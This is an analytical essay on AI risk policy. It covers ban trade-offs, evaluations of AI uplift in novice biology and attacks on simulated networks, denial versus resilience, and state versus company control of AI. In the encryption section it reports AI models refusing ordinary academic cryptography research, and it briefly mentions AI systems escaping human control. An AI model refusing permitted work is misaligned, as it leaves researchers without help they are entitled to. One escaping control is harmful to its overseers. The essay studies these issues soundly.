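| 1% | Complete ban | $60 billion | $500 billion | −$440 billion |
| 1% | Narrow rule | $30 billion | $10 billion | +$20 billion |
| 10% | Complete ban | $600 billion | $500 billion | +$100 billion |
| 10% | Narrow rule | $300 billion | $10 billion | +$290 billion |

When the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, the ban is better than no rule but worse than the narrow rule. It becomes the best choice only above about 16 per cent. A bigger disaster has the same effect as a likelier one, so a $200 trillion disaster would justify the ban even at 1 per cent. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction may therefore reasonably support a ban at quite low odds. But people may oppose the ban even at high odds if they expect most dangerous users to ignore it, because r would then be close to zero while law-abiding users still lost the benefits.

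Narrow rules are hard to write for AI. Klyman and Piliero point out that the same system that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, so a rule that blocks the second use may obstruct the first. Some general-purpose technologies also help protect people against the dangers they create. A ban on biotechnology, for instance, would stop work on vaccines and could leave the world less safe.

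The totals also don't show who bears the harm. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, warns that broad restrictions could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and argues for rules aimed at clearly defined dangerous uses.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The value of p is the hardest to estimate, and experiments can measure only parts of it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked on harmless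 versions of the tasks, without instruction, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. After combining all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

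AI may have helped despite these results. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The results make it unlikely that the models of that time had a very large effect on beginners. They are weaker evidence about newer models or about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer. A real attempt would also be harder than the trial, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project.

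The trial is still a useful correction to written tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But in the trial, models often gave novices incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

### AI against a hardened network

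A computer attack requires no manual skill, so a test on a simulated network resembles a real attack more closely. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its earlier, more weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

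The Zero Energy network represents a company that does sensitive research. Its builders did not plant any route for an attacker to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows computers. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models designed experiments and built their own tools to get past the defences. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

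NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risks. But AISI's test of the AI models was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems more directly than intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use.

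Most importantly, nobody was defending the target. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test in which CISA, the American cyber security agency, got into the networks of a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility's staff quickly isolated the intruders, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts. An AI attacker might therefore fail against alert defenders and still succeed against many real organisations. Some targets also remain too hard. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware the model solved 39 per cent of "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

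### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

A software repair is as easy to copy as an attack, which gives defenders a great advantage. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, the update protects everyone who installs it. Developers can also use AI to search their code for flaws before they release it. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the makers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne also expected many more attacks, because AI makes it much easier to find and exploit flaws that organisations have tolerated for years.

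Attackers can act sooner than defenders. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker doesn't have to care what an AI agent breaks, but a defender must make sure that an automated response won't switch off the defender's own equipment. Many organisations also take weeks to install updates, and some old machines never get them.

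In September 2026 software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software designed for security testing with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Total damage may not have risen, since some attackers may only have changed their tools. The reported rise fits the prediction in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make attacks faster and more numerous without changing what attackers want.

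Attackers seem to have the advantage for now, at least against organisations that are slow to update. Defenders could do better in the long run if AI removes flaws faster than it finds new ones. They may not have long to prepare. If open models stay six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, anyone could download a model with abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's by about mid-2027.

Biology is different because human bodies can't be repaired with an update, as software can. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and many countries waited much longer for doses. AI can speed up vaccine design, but design was already the quickest stage. Meanwhile, a contagious germ multiplies without further effort from the attacker.

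Physical work slows biological attackers too, as the trial with novices suggests, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own side. A biological attack is therefore much harder to carry out than a network attack, but much harder to stop once begun. If automated laboratories made manual skill unnecessary, attackers would no longer face their main obstacle, while defenders would still have to test vaccines and deliver them to billions of people.

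### Slow damage and sudden damage

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* argues that AI is less like a nuclear strike than like nuclear winter, the years of cold and failed harvests that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. It says AI is already doing cumulative damage through disinformation, fake images and social media algorithms that increase polarisation. It also warns that comparing AI to a nuclear strike could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

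Slow harms deserve this attention, but they are hard to measure. During the 2020 American election, researchers spent three months changing what thousands of Facebook and Instagram users saw, and found little effect on their political attitudes. This is evidence against a quick effect on individuals, but not against a gradual effect on a whole society. The evidence for sudden harm is also indirect. It comes mostly from tests, and no AI disaster has killed people on the scale of Hiroshima.

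AI could do both sudden and gradual damage, and one can lead to the other. Nuclear winter would begin with a sudden war, and a slow change can lead to a sudden disaster. If hospitals, banks and power companies gradually came to depend on the same few AI models, one fault or attack could disrupt all of them at once. Some people also fear that superintelligent AI could give one country a decisive lead over the rest, which might happen quickly after years of gradual progress.

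## Is it better to restrict access or to prepare for misuse?

Governments have kept nuclear weapons from terrorists mainly by guarding fissile material, and some people want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists in a similar way. Others expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do. They would put more effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Most proposals combine the two approaches, and the dispute is about which to rely on more.

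### The argument for denying access

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make an unusually full case for restriction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They would deter rival powers from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, but they consider terrorists too unpredictable to deter. They would therefore limit what terrorists are able to do. Toner restates their reasoning in five steps, roughly as follows:

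1. AI is becoming much better at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make it much easier to attack a power grid or create a new disease.
3. Enough people want to cause mass harm that some will try.
4. Society cannot reliably stop such attacks, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.
5. The only way to manage the danger is therefore to keep capable models from spreading.

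For the third step, Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult shows that such people exist, but is weaker evidence that a lack of information held them back. It had trained chemists and plenty of money, yet when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain.

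The fourth step depends on attackers having an advantage over defenders. Hendrycks and his co-authors say cures take much longer to develop than new germs, and that many viruses still have no cure. They also say that power and water systems can run for years or decades with known software flaws, because operators cannot interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser are much safer. Their general rule is to let a technology spread if it helps defenders more, and to limit it if it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic.

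### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to deny access. The first is to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that named the buyer of each chip, and owners would have to report every resale or move. New firmware, the software built into a chip, could use the time signals take to reach known landmarks to estimate the chip's location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip could also stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed its permission to run. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

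The second is to protect model weights from theft by terrorists and disloyal insiders. Companies would let fewer employees access the weights and would check new staff more thoroughly, with help from intelligence agencies. The authors think stopping the most capable states would take years and would drive away foreign researchers whom American companies need. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, since nobody can recall published weights.

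The third approach is to build safeguards into the models that companies offer to the public. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal activity relates to weapons. Identity checks would let genuine virologists bypass some of these safeguards. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable if somebody used their model to cause great harm.

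The layers are meant to make up for one another's weaknesses. That works against a thief or a dishonest customer, but much less well against a foreign company that publishes its model's weights. Nobody then has to steal the model, users can strip out its safeguards, and running it takes few chips. The proposed ban on publication therefore matters more than the other layers, and it would need China's agreement because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

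### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner accepts the first four steps but rejects the fifth, because falling costs would make denying access increasingly intrusive and ineffective. She would instead use the "adaptation buffer", the period before an ability spreads widely, to prepare, since defenders already know by then what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer without permanently restricting access to a new ability. Developers can delay its wide release, and researchers can forecast it earlier so that preparations start sooner.

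Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, are more worried about what restrictions do to liberty. They describe three marks of what they call extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before the harm has occurred.
- It burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools somebody else might misuse.
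- It bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan consider American export controls on chips a modest intervention, and they think testing models before release could give defenders more time. They object to relying mainly on restricting access, because a single discovery that made models cheaper to train could suddenly make the restrictions ineffective and leave an unprepared society exposed.

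### Where defenders can step in

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions act on the first two stages, and the paper lists three kinds of adaptation that can still help afterwards. In the table, the power grid examples come from the paper, while the disease examples are mostly Toner's suggestions, sorted by the same scheme.

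| Type of measure | Attack on a power grid | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: prevent or discourage the dangerous use | Agreements to track and prosecute attackers across borders | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence: stop the use from causing the initial harm | AI tools that find and repair software flaws | Stocks of masks, vaccines that work against many strains |
| Remedy: limit the damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Early detection of outbreaks, rapid production of treatments |

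Denial is therefore not the only way to lower the chance of a successful attack, even if one success would be too many. Suppose that 20 groups obtain a capable model and each has a 5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%

Restrictions that halved the number of groups would reduce this to 40 per cent. Defences that halved each group's chance of success would also reduce it to 40 per cent, and doing both would reduce it to 22 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that the fifth step also depends on governments being able to keep models from attackers more easily than they can make attacks fail.

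### Will the defence be ready in time?

Preparation works only if the defence is in place before the capability is widely available. In symbols,

D ≤ W + G

Defenders have two periods in which to prepare: the warning before any AI model has the dangerous ability, and the time from the first such model to wide availability. Together, these must be at least as long as the time needed to put the defence in place. If a hospital group needs 12 months to replace its vulnerable computers and wide availability comes 6 months after the first dangerous model, the group must start 6 months before that model exists. Better forecasts give defenders more warning, restrictions delay wide availability, and faster repairs shorten the time needed to put the defence in place.

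Incomplete preparation works better against some harms than others. A country that protects nine in ten hospitals against hackers in time has removed most of the danger, but a contagious disease that starts in one unprepared city can spread to prepared ones.

### Project Glasswing and the software backlog

With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined restricted access with preparation for misuse. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

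Fixing flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62 per cent were serious, which suggests nearly 3,900 overall. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

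Maintainers would have had to fix about 780 flaws a month to repair 3,900 in the roughly five months before a broadly similar open model appeared. They fixed at most about 50 a month, the rate if all 75 repairs came in the six weeks after the launch. The comparison is harsh because maintainers usually have 90 days to respond, and Anthropic expected many more repairs to follow. Anthropic also thought it had missed some unannounced fixes.

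Organisations with paid staff did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using a publicly available Anthropic model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in code they owned. These are Anthropic's figures about its own products, but they suggest that funding open-source maintainers would shorten D more than better tools for finding flaws would.

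In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June the company invited about 150 more organisations to join the project. On 9 June, 18 days after the May statement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Selected defenders therefore had about nine weeks with little competition. Attackers who could not bypass Fable 5's safeguards had to wait until September for the open model GLM-5.3.

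In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The next month, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

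Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and the backlog supports their view. Schools, small hospitals and local governments also depend on software that nobody in the programme was checking. But without the delay, attackers would have had the model when even the largest companies were only starting their repairs.

### Two flaws in PHP

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Website owners had only days to prepare. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited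 access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. This was a modest success for preparation, because defenders found the flaws first and some site owners could protect themselves within hours by limiting access to their sites. Denying researchers the models might have left the flaws for somebody else to find. The outcome also involved luck, because an attacker who found the same flaws first would have given no warning.

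### Weaknesses in encryption

AI companies published some discoveries about cryptography in 2026 and withheld others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. In December the companies said their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet, but kept the details secret.

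On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics, which experts chose for its resistance to future quantum computers. The NSA and two other government bodies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

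Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also moved up the change to their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They said that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act".

The replacement cryptography was ready because governments had prepared for quantum computers. The American standards agency NIST began looking for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, notes that AI found the new flaws without a quantum computer, but that they probably affect the same older systems that quantum computers threaten. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, had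 written in July that AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, because the world was already changing its methods. Defenders only had to implement the new standards, which had taken eight years to develop.

Many organisations may still take years to install an update. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the episode has made the ability to swap algorithms the real measure of readiness. An update also cannot protect messages that a spy has already recorded, hoping to decrypt them later.

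Secrecy gave attackers less to copy, but defenders who didn't know about the problem had no reason to hurry. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer, months before the public warning. It also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. The NSA disputes such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

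Withholding the details of an attack on encryption while people replace the vulnerable systems is much easier to justify than stopping the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Shafi Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that AI models have begun refusing to help academics with ordinary cryptographic research, including work they would have helped with weeks earlier. If that continues, restrictions meant to protect encryption could leave fewer people testing its replacement.

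If the NSA did secretly ask researchers to pause their work, the request would have all three features that Kapoor and Narayanan identify. It would be precautionary, burden researchers who had attacked nobody, and bypass the legislature. The request might still have been right, because theft of an unfinished attack could do great harm, but the government would need a strong justification.

### Diseases and the limits of both approaches

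Biology is the hardest case for people who rely on preparation. Suppose scientists need eight years to develop and deploy a drug that works against many kinds of virus, and a dangerous AI ability becomes widely available eight months after it first appears. Those eight months are about a twelfth of the time scientists need. Even if the delay were twice as long, the world would be without the drug for more than six years after the ability became widely available.

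The same example is just as much of a problem for people who rely on denial, since they would have to keep the ability scarce for all eight years. If the cost of training a model with that ability started at $100 million and halved every eight months, it would fall to about $24,000 after twelve halvings. Governments would then have to watch everybody who could afford that. Slower progress would make the task easier, but one published model could make it impossible much sooner.

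Some biological defences are quicker to build and work against many diseases, so nobody has to know which germ an attacker will choose. Governments can buy masks in bulk, monitor for outbreaks and require DNA suppliers to check their orders. They can do this before the danger is certain. Toner thought in 2025 that there was already enough warning about models helping novices make known pathogens. The later laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from the models of that time, which suggests that the warning came early enough to be useful.

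Checks on DNA orders also fit both approaches. Like nuclear controls, they deny attackers a physical product they need. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend such checks as a form of resilience, while Hendrycks and colleagues cite them as an example for AI safeguards to follow. An attacker who can download an AI model must still obtain materials to make a biological weapon, so the checks keep working after the model has spread.

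### What permanent denial would require

To contain a capability indefinitely, governments would have to control much more than chips. Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to restrict open-weight models and online access to closed ones, and to license new releases. They ask whether supporters of such controls would also limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed banning the distribution of bomb-making instructions online. The eventual law was narrower and covered people who knowingly helped a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that AI controls would grow instead, because each advance would create a new reason to extend them.

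Supporters of restriction reasonably reply that a government can lift an unnecessary restriction a year later but cannot recall a dangerous model from thousands of computers. This justifies caution before the first release of a new ability, but it is a much weaker reason for controls after several countries have published equivalent models.

Resilience is also politically harder to achieve than restriction, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A president can restrict a few AI companies quickly, whereas better defences need money from legislators and work by hospitals, water companies and many government agencies. They describe the American government's record on this as underwhelming. If officials use a delay only to postpone these decisions, D stays as long as before and the delay achieves little.

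### Where the two positions agree

The two sides would support many of the same measures for the next year or two. Toner favours keeping the newest models private for a time and thinks all three of the means proposed by Hendrycks and his co-authors may have a place. She reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can adapt. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time. The two sides disagree about what happens when the delay ends. Hendrycks and his co-authors still want to keep the most dangerous abilities from terrorists, while Toner expects that effort to fail and wants the defences to be ready.

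Toner acknowledges that even a well-used buffer might be too short if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. Her objection does not apply to tracking the most advanced models, which need huge clusters of chips. She thinks export controls cannot stop somebody with eight chips in a basement but could realistically limit who can build those clusters. She also thinks security features in chips might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

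Her argument also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. People have long adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never had to deal with machines more capable than themselves. A buffer before wide availability would help little if the first such system caused harm while still inside the company that built it.

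## Should governments or private companies control a technology this powerful?

Delays, safeguards and limited releases all require someone to decide who may use an AI model. The company that built the model usually decides, whereas no company decides who may use a nuclear weapon. In 2026 several American writers argued that governments would not, or should not, accept this difference for long.

### How the United States divided nuclear technology

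Congress chose government control of nuclear technology within a year of Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it the owner of all fissile material in the country and nearly every plant that could produce it. The act barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. Information about weapon design was secret from the moment anyone worked it out, even a private citizen using a public library, unless the commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule is still law, and in 1979 the government used it to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

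The government monopoly covered ownership and decisions, but contractors did much of the work. In the late 1940s General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Companies still assemble American warheads under contract, but they cannot sell the warheads or choose their targets.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, although the government still owned the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. Outsiders could challenge a licence. In 1956 the commission let a company start building a reactor near Detroit, and trade unions objected that nobody had shown it would be safe. Their case went to the Supreme Court, which upheld the permit in 1961.

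A similar division would be harder for AI. Bomb material differs from ordinary reactor fuel, so the law could treat the two differently, but the same AI model can keep accounts and break into networks. The American government had also paid for the whole nuclear programme, so in 1946 it had no private industry to displace. AI companies raised their own money and had hundreds of millions of users before any government considered taking them over.

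### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Until early 2026, Anthropic was the only company whose leading AI models American officials could use on classified systems. Its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The company said that current AI was too unreliable to run such weapons, though it did not object to them in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon demanded permission for any lawful use, in a statement quoted by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026).

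On 27 February Pentagon head Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Such a ban would have cut the company off from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres it relies on, but Ben Thompson notes that the law covers only work on government contracts. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to force Anthropic to drop its conditions. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was treating his company as a danger to national security while also treating its product as essential to it.

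Even critics of the designation accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that in the Pentagon's position he would probably have refused the deal, because an army cannot let a supplier switch off something it depends on. Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, thought the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and given its reasons. Both objected to the government threatening to ruin a company for refusing to sell on the government's terms.

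Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning could apply to any supplier that can change a model after delivering it, including Anthropic's competitors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

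### The argument from nuclear weapons

The dispute led several writers to make a broader argument for state control. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI is, or soon will be, as powerful as nuclear weapons.
2. No state lets a private company decide how power of that kind is used.
3. The state will therefore take control of advanced AI, or ought to.

In January, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Ben Thompson takes this comparison literally. He argues that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. A company with comparable power would limit what the American government could do, and the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He thinks Anthropic must either leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or expect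 the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Most of that is a prediction about how states behave. Thompson says he does not want Anthropic destroyed, and that current models are obviously not powerful enough to rival the American military. He recommends the milder steps of passing new surveillance laws and strengthening oversight by elected officials. He also favours open-source AI, because he expects AI to be the best defence against AI. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction, because subduing the company that made a model does not give a government control of it once everybody has downloaded it.

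The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026) that a state that cannot defeat a private army can no longer enforce its laws, so any state will try to seize control of advanced AI once it seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Smith, who describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a friend, advises companies to submit. He says that American law already lets people own guns but not tanks with working main guns or nuclear bombs. He is slightly wrong about the tanks, because federal law lets a private owner keep a working tank gun if the government has approved its registration, though each explosive shell needs a separate registration.

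Erik Torenberg works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and defence companies. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), he imagines that a private company built the first atomic bomb in 1945. President Truman wants to buy two, but the company offers him a version that disarms itself over any populated area, while keeping unrestricted bombs for itself. Torenberg admits that the right response is not obvious. He argues that anyone who would deny governments military AI must explain who deserves that power instead, but he does not predict what governments will do.

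The second premise combines a company's decision to set conditions on what it sells with a decision to use a weapon itself. McBombalds does both, but in the Pentagon dispute Anthropic claimed only the right to set conditions. Governments sometimes accept such conditions even in war. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian naval drone attack, and the Pentagon responded the next year by signing a contract for Starlink in Ukraine. The episode shows that a government can secure a military service without taking over the supplier, but it does not refute the prediction, because Starlink is far less powerful than a nuclear weapon.

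The conclusion is also vague, because "control" could mean refusing to buy a model, testing it before release, or owning the company. The nuclear comparison would justify government ownership only if AI could not be divided between government and private companies, as nuclear technology was in 1954. Even if states do seize AI, as predicted, it does not follow that they should.

### Is AI closer to a bomb or to industry?

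Patel rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons for two reasons. He writes that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, with thousands of applications in every part of the economy. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including bombers and poison gas, and free societies banned or regulated those weapons without giving the state control of every factory. Patel would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyber attacks, and pass laws against government abuse. His other reason is that the Pentagon had half a dozen other companies to buy from.

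The historical claim is right about peacetime but too simple about war, when democracies have commandeered whole industries, though they have usually given them back. The American government ran the country's railways from December 1917 until March 1920, and the navy took over private radio stations. After the First World War, the navy asked Congress to make its control of radio permanent, and Congress refused. In 1942 the government ordered car makers to stop producing civilian cars. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

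Industrialisation sometimes gave one company enormous capacity. Standard Oil controlled about nine-tenths of American oil refining by 1880, and the Supreme Court did not break it up until 1911. The East India Company is an older case, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) gives it as an example of a company that took on the character of a state. In the early nineteenth century it governed much of India and had an army of roughly 200,000 men. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858, after a major rebellion.

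The best objection to Patel's comparison is his own forecast that AI systems will make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the armed forces, government and business within 20 years. Neither company in his comparison supplied the labour for every other industry. If three companies provided the AI workforce, they would have more economic power than any firm of the industrial age.

Patel's answer is competition, and he writes that within 12 months almost anyone will be able to train a model as good as today's best. That overstates how fast training gets cheaper. If the best model costs $100 million today, an equally good one would cost about $6 million after a year at the fast rate of progress given earlier, and about $35 million at the slow rate. But most people would not need to train one, because they could download an open model that was only months behind. Patel accepts that his case depends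 on this, and agrees that if a single organisation could build overwhelming weapons that nobody else could match, it should not be a private company.

Competition also means that a company's refusal protects people only briefly, as Patel shows with surveillance. He estimates that the United States has 100 million security cameras. A model that looked at one frame from each camera every ten seconds would process about 3.15 million frames per camera each year. At 1,000 tokens (small units of data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, the yearly cost is

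100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 × $0.10 ÷ 1 million ≈ $32 billion

Patel assumes that this cost will fall tenfold each year, which would bring it to about $300 million in two years. This estimate excludes the cost of collecting the video and acting on the results. Even so, a government that could afford the surveillance would not need Anthropic's permission, because it could use an open model. Patel concludes that only laws and political norms can prevent mass surveillance.

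He is less sure how to regulate the companies. He fears that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a president could use them to punish a company whose model criticises government policy. This is a stronger reason to write narrow laws with a right of appeal than to pass no new law, since officials have already used existing statutes against Anthropic.

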